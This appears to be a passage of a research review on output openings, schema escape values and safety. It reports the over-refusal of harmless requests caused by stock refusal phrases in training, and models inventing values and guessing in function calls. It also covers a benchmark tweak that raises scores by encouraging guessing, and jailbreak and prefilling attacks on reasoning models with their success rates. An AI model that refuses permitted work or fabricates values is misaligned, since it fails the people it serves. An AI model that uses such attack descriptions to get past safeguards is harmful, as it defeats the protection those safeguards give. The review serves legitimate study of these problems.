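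Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got a very different result with two of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to answer trivia questions from five supplied passages, using an enforced schema that began with a decision field, either "answer" or "abstain". When the passages didn't contain the answer, both models abstained at least 96% of the time, even when the prompt didn't say when to abstain.

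A model may find it easier to make a separate decision at the start correctly than to choose an escape value listed among ordinary values. But Setiawan also prompted the models to use only the supplied passages, and those passages contained nothing like a count of likes to guess from. Neither study varied only the position of the escape value.

The decision field was much less effective when a passage was misleading. Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer and put it among four that contained no answer. The prompt now told the models to abstain if the passages were insufficient. Three small models still answered 41.6% of the time on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. With good passages, the instruction to abstain reduced the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and almost half of the answers no longer given had been correct.

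Setiawan also asked the models to reason about the passages before deciding. This only reduced the 41.6% to 37.8%, and Setiawan concludes that reasoning adds little. However, the enforced schema put the decision first and the reasoning last, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning first would help.

Function calls raise the same problem, because their required arguments work like required fields. *When2Call* (2025) uses the term "parameter hallucination" for calling a function when the user hasn't supplied the necessary information. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, studied such cases in BFCL, a widely used test of function calling. They found 223 pairs of requests that were identical except that one version lacked a necessary value or function. Seven models tried to carry out an action, such as placing an order, on 83% to 98% of the complete requests and on 22% to 48%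 of the incomplete ones, although they could always reply in prose and ask for what was missing. Not all of the calls on incomplete requests contained an invented value, since about half of the pairs removed a function rather than a value.

BFCL's official score does not count the turn on which the model should ask for the missing value. Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking. On the tasks with a missing value, its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, while the share of incomplete requests on which it tried to act doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%. Developers who use this score to choose or train models may therefore favour guessing.

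### Designing the schema

The evidence is strongest for adding a "not stated" option to every required field that has a fixed list of values. This takes almost no effort, and it reduced GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 100% to zero on both posts and tickets. Many of the other models didn't use the option, so developers should test their chosen model on inputs that lack the answer. They should also test it on inputs that contain the answer, to check whether it selects "not stated" when it shouldn't.

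Null can do the same job, and it has an advantage over leaving a field out. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish the two because a missing field may mean that the model overlooked information in the source. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs requires every field to be present and recommends allowing null to imitate an optional one. If a field has a closed list of values, the list should also include null. The guide's example allows null as a type but lists only "F" and "C", so null would be invalid under the standard rules of JSON Schema.

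Yes/no fields need a third value because a document that doesn't mention an event is different from one that rules it out. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) describes a schema for hospital discharge summaries in which 17 three-state fields record whether the notes document particular events and plans.

The prompt should explain when to use the escape value, even if the field's description already does, because Lin found that some models make poor use of definitions that appear only in the schema. Marking gaps in the input, for example with "no transcript available", is another simple precaution. Putting a decision field before the answer looks promising for small models. A reasoning field could come before the decision, but nobody has yet tested that order on unanswerable questions.

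## Experiments on safety openings, harm and reasoning

A short phrase about safety at the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought can make the model much less harmful, usually with little loss of accuracy if the model then reasons as normal. Openings that contain a refusal or end the reasoning reduce harm further but usually make the model much worse at mathematics. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and one attempt to repeat the best-known result on newer models found almost no benefit.

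### Why safety depends on the first few tokens

A model doesn't need safety training to continue a refusal. Qi and colleagues showed this with the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Without a fixed opening, base Gemma produced harmful output for 85.4% of the 330 harmful instructions. When its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 2.1% for the safety-trained version without a fixed opening. Base models probably learn this from ordinary text, where people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it.

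Safety training can therefore appear to work while changing little more than the opening. To measure how far into a response its effect reached, Qi and colleagues ran a base model and its safety-trained version on the same harmful answers and compared their probabilities for the next token at each position $k$, using the KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

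The measured difference between the token predictions of a safety-trained model and its base model is zero when the two agree exactly. For both Llama and Gemma, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Because a safety-trained model predicts later tokens much as the base model does, its safety often fails when a response starts with something other than a refusal.

Part of the reason is how training examples are written. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and they don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then stop. When training instead rewards the model for its own responses, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never opens any other way, so training has almost no chance to correct what would follow a different opening.

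Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a second reason, which holds even though the training examples contain complete refusals. They call the tendency of a model to carry on with whatever kind of response it has begun autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has started, its later tokens are easy to predict, so they teach the model little. Training on an example raises the score $z$ of each token in it, and the strength of the push depends on the probability $p$ that the model already gives to that token:

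$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of its reply to a harmful request. The training push toward that token is one minus its probability, or 0.98. If the model gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push toward "request" is 0.01. The push on the first token is therefore about a hundred times as large as the push on the later token in the same example.

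Lyu and colleagues proved a general version of this for two common kinds of safety training, imitating example responses and learning from preferences between responses. The proof assumes that late tokens have probabilities close to 1. To check this, they measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the tokens in refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. At 0.5 the push is half its maximum, so the model still learns from later tokens, though less than from early ones. Some of that remaining push affects only wording, such as "request" instead of "question", and not safety.

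Training can also teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the training cases the refusal came only after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Attacks that gave the model a different opening succeeded 42% to 57% of the time before this training and 3% to 5% of the time afterwards. The model became only slightly less useful. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

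Another remedy is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's first tokens. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for a harmless purpose can make it less safe. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, set much higher for the first five tokens than for the rest. This kept the harmful-response rate at 3.2% and lowered the summary score only from 51.7 to 50.1. The trade-off was worse when they fine-tuned the same model on school mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful-response rate only to 3.3%, and the penalty cut accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, though it did not reduce Gemma's accuracy.

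### Eight tokens about safety

Jeung and colleagues trained models to use the opening "Let's think about safety first", which isn't itself a refusal. They tested it on reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model. These models had little resistance to harmful requests. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 40 harmful prompts and 40 solved mathematics problems took 20 steps and a minute and a half.

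Jeung and colleagues compared the result with two earlier methods that each took more than seven hours of training. Direct refusal trains the model to reject harmful requests without reasoning about them. SafeChain trains it on complete examples of safe reasoning and safe answers.

| Test of the 8B model | Original model | Direct refusal | SafeChain | Trained safety opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
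| Harm, StrongReject | 37.3 | 20.8 | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| Harm, BeaverTails | 36.2 | 16.5 | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| Success of PAIR attacks | 95.0 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 26.3 |
| MMLU | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| MATH500 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| GPQA | 44.4 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 48.0 |
| AIME24 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 43.4 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.6 |

The reduction in harm is large and appears on every harm test. The perfect score on StrongReject comes from only 60 of its prompts, and a model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 60 attempts. BeaverTails, with 1,000 prompts, is the better guide. PAIR attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

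This model's accuracy on MATH500 fell by 6.4 points, more than with either of the other methods, although the paper's abstract says that the method maintains reasoning performance. Wrong answers rose from 48 to 80 out of 500, which is unlikely to be chance. The other reasoning results are too noisy to offset this drop. AIME24, the 2024 round of the AIME competition, has 30 problems, so the fall from 53.3% to 50.0% is a single problem. The GPQA scores match a test of 198 questions, on which the gain is seven questions.

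The stable MMLU score suggests that the training didn't damage the model's stored knowledge. It probably doesn't measure the opening's effect, because the evaluation software that Jeung and colleagues used normally scores MMLU by first-token probability, without generating the phrase.

It isn't clear why this trained model lost 6.4 points of accuracy on MATH500. Inserting the phrase without training lowered the 8B model's score by 9.8 points, to 80.6%, so the phrase itself can reduce accuracy. The total running time on the test also fell by 30%, which suggests that the model reasoned for less time. But the trained model wrote the phrase only 0.22 times per MATH500 response and took slightly longer than the original. If the phrase lowered its accuracy by 9.8 points whenever it appeared, that would explain only about 2 of the 6.4 points. The rest of the loss may come from the training, perhaps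 from the solved problems in it.

The loss doesn't appear in every model. The 7-billion-parameter model, whose training used 400 harmful prompts and no mathematics, lost only 0.4 points after training and 0.2 points with the phrase inserted. With the phrase inserted, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models lost a point or less, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost 4.6 points. A developer can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another of similar size.

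The phrase works much better at the start of the reasoning than at the end. Jeung and colleagues also let the model reason first and then added "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety", by which point the model had already planned its answer. On StrongReject, the opening gave harm scores 30.4 points lower than the closing reminder in the 7B model and 18.1 points lower in the 8B model. Adding these differences to the opening's scores puts harm with the reminder at about 45 and 28, compared with 49 and 37 with no phrase.

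### Openings that refuse or end the reasoning

The wording of a trained opening matters a great deal. Jeung and colleagues used the same settings to train two other versions of the 8B model, one to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" and the other with "I can't answer this question for safety reasons".

| Trained opening | Harm, BeaverTails | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
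| None | 36.2 | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 2.0 | 75.8 | 42.9 | 36.7 |

Both new openings reduced harm more than the original phrase did, but they also hurt performance in mathematics far more. The researchers had paired the openings only with harmful prompts, but the models also used them on harmless ones. When asked to convert money between currencies, the model with the original phrase began with it, worked through the exchange rates and gave the right answer, 1,250. The two models with the new openings declined to answer.

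"Let's think about safety first" is a true, or at least harmless, way to open a solution to a mathematics problem, and the model can still continue with the solution. If the opening is instead "I think it's a harmful request", it makes a false claim about the problem, and a refusal naturally follows. Like a mistaken "Yes" to a factual question, this opening is a wrong first answer that the rest of the response then supports.

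The results don't distinguish the damage per use of the opening from the effect of how often the model used it. Reporting how often each of the two new phrases appeared per response on MATH500, as with the original phrase (0.22), would separate these effects. It might also explain why the milder-sounding statement about harm did more damage than the outright refusal.

Other openings reduce harm by removing the reasoning. ZeroThink closes the reasoning block as soon as it opens. LessThink inserts a statement that the model can answer without thinking much, then closes the block. Neither needs training, so Jeung and colleagues compared them with their own phrase used without training. The harm score below is the average for StrongReject and BeaverTails.

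| Model | Inserted opening | Harm | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 36.8 | 53.3 | 90.4 |
| 8B | ZeroThink | 4.1 | 40.0 | 86.2 |
| 8B | LessThink | 10.2 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
| 8B | Safety phrase | 15.3 | 53.3 | 80.6 |
| 14B | None | 32.9 | 70.0 | 94.8 |
| 14B | ZeroThink | 4.3 | 13.3 | 76.2 |
| 14B | LessThink | 5.0 | 20.0 | 77.6 |
| 14B | Safety phrase | 13.3 | 73.3 | 93.8 |
| 32B | None | 25.9 | 63.3 | 95.2 |
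| 32B | ZeroThink | 3.0 | 30.0 | 82.6 |
| 32B | LessThink | 4.5 | 20.0 | 80.8 |
| 32B | Safety phrase | 11.8 | 60.0 | 95.0 |

On AIME24, the 14B model solved 22 of the 30 problems with the safety phrase and 4 with ZeroThink. Even with so few problems, that gap is far too large to be chance. The model solved only one more problem with the phrase than with no opening, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

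ZeroThink was the safest option in every model, producing roughly a quarter to a third as much harm as the safety phrase. Reasoning seems to make harmful answers more likely in these models. Jeung and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions "out of curiosity", where the model may conclude in its reasoning that the user means no harm. Skipping the reasoning could be sensible for a product that only answers simple questions.

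The 8B model is an exception on MATH500, where ZeroThink beat the safety phrase by 5.6 points. A model can still work through a problem in its visible reply after its reasoning block is closed, and this one apparently did. Its running time was 3,694 seconds without ZeroThink and 3,729 with it. With ZeroThink, the 7B model's time fell from 1,244 seconds to 450, and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 81.2%.

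### Repeating the result on other models

The models Jeung and colleagues used were unusually easy to improve because their safety was weak at the start. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on the newer Qwen3 models. HarmBench, like StrongReject, is a set of harmful requests. The reasoning score averages AIME24, MATH500, GPQA and GSM8K, with eight attempts at each problem.

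| Qwen3 model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | StrongReject, before | StrongReject, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4% | 67.6% | 66.5% | 60.1% | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| 1.7B | 52.7% | 54.1% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |
| 4B | 38.2% | 37.7% | 8.3% | 7.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |

The models reasoned about as well with safety openings as without them, but the openings barely changed the rate of harmful answers. Low starting rates can't explain the small change, because even the 4B model gave harmful answers to more than a third of the HarmBench requests without an opening.

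The Qwen3 models may never have properly learned the opening. Lee and colleagues trained small add-on matrices inside each model instead of changing all its parameters, and otherwise kept to the published settings of the methods they compared. Training for 20 to 100 steps may be too short for such matrices to have much effect. *ShallowDefend* reports a similar problem with Qwen3-8B. Four other safety methods left that model's scores indistinguishable from the original's until their settings were changed, and one needed a higher learning rate and longer training.

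The experiment is therefore good evidence that the recipe doesn't transfer automatically to new models, but weak evidence about the phrase's effect. Inserting the phrase into Qwen3's reasoning without any training would quickly show whether the phrase or the training failed.

Lee and colleagues had more success with complete responses than with an opening. They told a model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, collected its reasoning and refusal, and kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted. They then trained the model to give those responses to the prompt alone. In the 1.7B model, this cut harmful responses from 52.7% to 28.7% on HarmBench and from 36.1% to 9.6% on StrongReject, while its average reasoning score fell by only half a point. Evidently, the model could recognise many of the requests as harmful but didn't refuse them without the instruction.

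Inserted phrases have stronger support from experiments on models that also take images. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, tested six open reasoning models of this kind. Training for reasoning can make such models less safe. Attacks from the Hades test set succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL.

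Their method inserts a phrase only when the model needs it:

1. The model writes one step of its reasoning.
2. A second model scores how safe the reasoning is so far.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the step stays and the model continues.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the system discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again.

This reduced the success rate of Hades attacks on R1-Onevision to 5.7%, well below the rate for the model R1-Onevision was built from. On another test set, attack success against LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%, presumably because the second model rarely flagged anything in ordinary mathematics. The method is therefore less disruptive than inserting a phrase into every response, but it requires running the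 second model throughout.

Ghosal and colleagues then limited the system's interventions to the first few steps. In the three models they tested this way, most of the benefit came within the first three steps, and often within two. Later steps tended to stay safe without intervention. This fits Jeung and colleagues' finding that a reminder after the reasoning has little effect.

The phrase also has to mention safety. "Wait, think safely" raised the scores above the threshold, but "Wait, think again" did not. Without the phrase, even the safest of 20 candidate steps sampled from the model scored too low on average. With it, two candidates were enough. The model could continue safely, but it gave safe continuations so little probability that sampling hardly ever produced one.

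The researchers picked the phrase using 500 examples from the same four test sets they used for evaluation, so it may work less well on unfamiliar attacks.

### One forced token

A safety opening can be as short as one token. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 72 refusals from each of several models and examined how they began. Every refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B began with the token "I", as did more than 85% of those from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. Every refusal from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also began with "I".

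Their defence draws the first token of every response from these observed openings, so that token is nearly always "I", and then lets the model continue normally. It does this for harmless requests too, without checking whether a request is harmful.

"I" isn't a refusal, but it makes one more likely, by the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{I}) = \frac{P(\text{I} \mid \text{refusal})\; P(\text{refusal})}{P(\text{I})}$$

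An invented example shows how forcing one common first word can help a great deal under attack and do little damage otherwise. Suppose an attack has reduced a model's chance of refusing to 20%. All its refusals start with "I", but only 5% of its harmful answers do. Then "I" starts 24% of all responses, and forcing it raises the chance of a refusal to 0.20/0.24, or 83%. Now suppose the model refuses a harmless request 1% of the time and starts 20% of its helpful answers with "I". Forcing "I" then raises the chance of a refusal only to about 5%.

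Gu and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack, mostly with 50 prompts each. The average success rate fell from 78.5% to 8.0% for Vicuna, from 50.8% to 15.0% for Qwen2.5, and from 11.0% to 1.0% for Llama-2. They used a crude measure of success, counting any response that contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. GPT-4's ratings of harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell similarly, and the average for Qwen2.5 dropped from 2.9 to 1.6. They also tried an attack designed around the fixed first token, and it never succeeded. But they used only 20 prompts and developed the attack on Llama-2 alone, so it was a fairly easy test for the other three models.

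General usefulness hardly changed. On 800 ordinary instructions, GPT-4 gave Llama-2's answers an average of 4.11 out of 5 without the forced token and 4.05 with it. The effect on programming and school mathematics varied more:

| Model | Programming, free opening | Programming, forced token | Mathematics, free opening | Mathematics, forced token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 14.0% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
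| Vicuna-7B | 16.5% | 14.6% | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 63.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.5% | 51.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Gu and colleagues describe the losses as extremely marginal, which is fair for mathematics but understates the loss in programming. In mathematics, "I" can begin a sentence such as "I will calculate the total first" without affecting the working. Qwen2.5 failed 14 more of the programming test's 164 tasks, even though the researchers had removed the introductory sentence before running the code. Either the models wrote worse code after a sentence of prose, or the clean-up missed some correct programs. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that a forced "I" conflicts with any task that must return only JSON.

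Forcing more tokens quickly makes the defence worse, because "I cannot" already commits the model to refusing, while "I" still allows a reply such as "I'm happy to help". With the first two tokens of a refusal, Llama-2's usefulness score was 11% below the original and its harm score was no better than with one token. With the first four, usefulness was 23.5% below the original and harm improved by only about 3%.

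### An assessment before the decision

All these openings either use the same words whatever the user has asked, or depend on training or a second model to decide when to use them. In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes its own opening in a fixed format. In the first line, it assesses what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm. In the second, it gives a decision, such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", before replying. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent.

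The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. They tried two rewards. The first only checks whether the model's decision matches the conversation's known type, so it needs no judge. The second uses another model to judge the reply, and also lets the model being trained choose to redirect the user to something safe.

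| Model | Version | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies, attacks written by people | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format requested, no training | 66.3% | 44.3% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained, decision checked | 90.4% | 58.5% | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained, reply judged | 92.9% | 71.1% | 5.2 |
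| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Format requested, no training | 71.8% | 46.9% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained, decision checked | 93.4% | 75.2% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained, reply judged | 87.6% | 63.1% | 7.0 |

The format alone helped, especially in Qwen3, but most of the improvement in Llama came from training. The best competing method, trained on the same conversations, averaged 86.3% for Llama and 85.7% for Qwen3. Attacks written by people still succeeded at least a quarter of the time. The trained models also became stricter overall, and false refusals at least doubled on one standard test.

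To find out which part of the opening mattered, the researchers trained versions of Llama that omitted either the assessment line or the decision line. Removing the decision reduced safety on every test and made the model less safe than the original against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less, but the model refused more harmless requests. The decision seems to control the reply, and the assessment helps the model decide correctly. This is a good reason to put the assessment first, like a reasoning field in JSON.

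In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's assessment and decision in 104 harmful conversations with ones they had written, then let the model write the reply. Forcing "REFUSE" made every reply safe, even in models with no extra training, much as a refusal phrase does in a base model. Forcing "COMPLY" made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision, so a wrong decision alone no longer determined whether the reply was safe.

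Training appears to have left the models' general abilities intact. After training, each model's average over six tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, was within 0.6 points of its original score. But the researchers ran these tests without the chat template, as plain text for the model to complete, so the model never wrote an assessment or a decision. The untrained models scored the same with and without the instruction to use the format, which confirms that the instruction played no part. The tests therefore don't measure whether a model solves problems or recalls facts as well when it has to write a safety assessment first.

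## Experiments on openings, factual accuracy and false refusals

Safety openings might make a model less accurate on factual questions, but nobody has shown this convincingly. The study that most directly reports a trade-off between safety and accuracy has noisy results, and its models may rarely have used the openings. There is much stronger evidence that a model refuses many more harmless requests when every refusal in its training data starts with the same phrase.

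### A reported loss of factual accuracy

Developers often delete stock introductions that begin with words such as "Certainly!" from fine-tuning data. Tomar and colleagues tested whether they should. They used three of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and trained separate copies of each for safety, mathematics, programming and factual accuracy. GPT-4.1 first rewrote the training responses in a standard format without stock phrases. The researchers then added one of five phrases to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. The table gives the share of safe responses on the first four tests and accuracy on the others:

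| Test | 1.5B, no phrases | 1.5B, all phrases | 7B, no phrases | 7B, all phrases | 8B, no phrases | 8B, all phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 40.0 | 40.0 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| StrongReject | 6.0 | 5.0 | 23.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| WildChat | 93.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 44.7 | 48.7 | 50.3 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K | 55.0 | 51.7 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 65.7 | 72.3 |
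| MATH500 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 31.0 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.7 | 17.1 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 5.0 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 39.5 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 31.5 | 23.5 | 43.5 | 39.0 | 56.5 | 47.5 |

Tomar and colleagues conclude that the phrases help with safety and mathematics but appear to "constrain the model's factual recall". They write that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell consistently in all three models, but the 7B model's open-ended accuracy rose from 20.0% to 23.5%.

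Each version of TruthfulQA had only 200 test questions. If a model's accuracy is $p_0$ without the phrases and $p_1$ with them, and each figure comes from $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

With 200 questions and accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is about 5 percentage points. The largest drop, from 56.5% to 47.5%, is 1.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time. None of the 30 differences in the table, including the gains in safety and mathematics, reaches two standard errors. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but it requires the individual results.

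Across the three models, average multiple-choice accuracy fell by 7.2 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, and all nine versions trained with phrases scored below the version of the same model trained without them. Chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But the nine comparisons share three baselines, and the paper reports only one training run for each condition, so ordinary variation between runs could still explain some of it. Average open-ended accuracy fell only slightly, from 21.5% to 20.7%.

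A problem with recall should produce the opposite pattern, with the damage mainly in the open-ended version, which has no answer options to recognise. TruthfulQA is also a poor test of recall because it mostly checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, for example about what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. A model may have learned the correct answer and still repeat the myth because the myth is more common in its training text.

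Tomar and colleagues didn't test any one copy of a model for both safety and accuracy, so their study doesn't show a tradeoff between the two. The copies that became slightly safer had trained on safety examples, and those that lost accuracy on TruthfulQA had trained on TruthfulQA questions. The phrases listed in the study don't mention safety or refusal, so they may have a different effect from "Let's think about safety first".

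### Whether the models learned the phrases

The paper is unclear about whether the phrases opened the prompts or the responses. Its formula puts them before the prompt, but elsewhere it describes them as coming at the beginning of responses. The appendix of examples doesn't resolve this, because it lists only the phrases for mathematics and says that the task prompt and the response stay the same while the phrase varies. If the formula is right, the models were trained on questions that began with "Certainly!" and then apparently tested on questions that didn't. That mismatch could lower accuracy slightly without changing how responses begin.

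The paper's training losses suggest that the models never learned to write the phrases. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so it is near zero when the model predicts the token well. Four of the five listed mathematics phrases begin with "Certainly", so a model that had learned to use them should give that word a probability of about 80%, or a loss of about 0.2. The word's average loss over training was 12.6, a probability of roughly three in a million. In the factual training it was 9.5, or about one in 14,000. The early steps raise the average because any new phrase is improbable at first, but figures this high mean that the phrase stayed improbable for most of the training. Tomar and colleagues don't report how often the trained models used a phrase when tested.

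They instead take the high loss as a sign that the phrases had an outsized influence on training. But in Lyu and colleagues' formula, the push on a token is one minus its probability, so it can't exceed 1. A token with the average loss in the mathematics data, 2.07, has a probability of about 13% and already gets a push of 0.87. The high loss therefore adds little to the phrases' influence, though they could still matter because they repeat so often.

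The study supports some caution about adding stock phrases to training data. Developers who add them should measure factual accuracy before and after. The study doesn't show that a model recalls fewer facts when its response has to start with a safety phrase.

### Refusal phrases in the training data

A typical training refusal has two parts, a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated them. They fine-tuned the base versions of four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones, changing only the refusals to the harmful ones. Some versions had both parts, some had one, and others had the phrase in a different position. The researchers then gave each model 550 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", and counted the false refusals:

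| Model | Phrase only | Phrase first, then explanation | Phrase at the end | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 60% | 44% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 48% | 40% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 53% | 37% | 29% |

Removing the phrase cut false refusals by 20 to 25 points, and moving it from the first sentence to the last cut them by 7 to 16. No model in the table complied with more than 6% of harmful requests. Training on explanations alone raised compliance on one of the two harmful test sets, from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. When GPT-5.1 judged the same responses, the difference almost disappeared. Attacks that reword harmful requests didn't succeed more often against the models trained only on explanations.

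The false refusal rates are high partly because the judge counted vague or evasive answers as refusals and the models had had very little other training. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of human evaluators. A commercial chatbot would refuse far fewer of these requests, so the differences between columns matter more than the rates themselves.

Kim and Kim ruled out some simpler causes of the advantage. It remained when they cut each explanation to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a refusal phrase. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts didn't close the gap either. Explanations that named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") produced fewer false refusals than ones that referred to "this kind of behavior" (25% against 37% in Llama). A specific explanation gives the model a reason that applies to counterfeiting but not to a balloon.

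An opening that isn't a refusal can also increase false refusals. In one version, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, and Llama's false refusals rose from 35% to 55%, almost as high as with the refusal phrase. Using 15 differently worded refusal phrases instead of a fixed one gave 45%. The model probably learned to treat "Thank you for asking!" as the start of a warning, because the phrase came before warnings about harmful requests. That would also explain why the neutral phrase in the experiments of Sok and colleagues, inserted at run time without any training, left factual accuracy almost unchanged.

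In another experiment, Kim and Kim trained five models, each with the refusal phrase added only to refusals of requests containing one risky word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They then tested each model on harmless requests containing each of the five words. For every word, the model that had seen the phrase with that word answered the fewest harmless requests containing it. If the phrase had no such effect, this result would occur about once in 3,000 tries. The phrase also affected requests containing words it hadn't been paired with. The share of harmless "money" requests answered fell from 60% to 42% even in the four models trained with the phrase on other words.

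To see which words most influenced the model's choice, the researchers blanked out one word of the prompt at a time and measured how much the entropy of the first token changed. After Llama was trained with refusal phrases, a risky-sounding word had the most effect in 48 of 79 harmless requests, and a word with little meaning had the most effect in another 24. After training on explanations alone, words that carried the meaning of the request had the most effect in 78 of the 79.

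Developers can also use the first token deliberately to control refusals. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a method that starts every training response with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and the other for answers. After training, the first token largely determines whether the model refuses, and developers can adjust how often it does. A version with five refusal tokens, one for each reason to refuse, lets developers control some kinds of refusal separately.

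Kim and Kim also measured general knowledge. Compared with training on explanations alone, adding the refusal phrase raised MMLU accuracy by 5.8 points in Llama, 3.6 in Gemma and 1.4 in Qwen, and lowered it by 4.3 in Mistral. These differences are too large to call "negligible", as the paper does, but their direction isn't consistent across models. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of prompting and training models to refuse in a more supportive way, reports a drop of about 4 points on MMLU. It doesn't isolate the opening from the rest of the refusal, so the first few tokens may not have contributed to the drop.

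### Similar prompts or repeated phrases

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that models refuse harmless prompts because they represent them almost the same way as harmful ones. One of the paper's harmful prompts asks about "terminating people I don't like", and one of its harmless prompts asks how to "eliminate jobs at my company". Training a model to refuse the first prompt makes it more likely to refuse the second.

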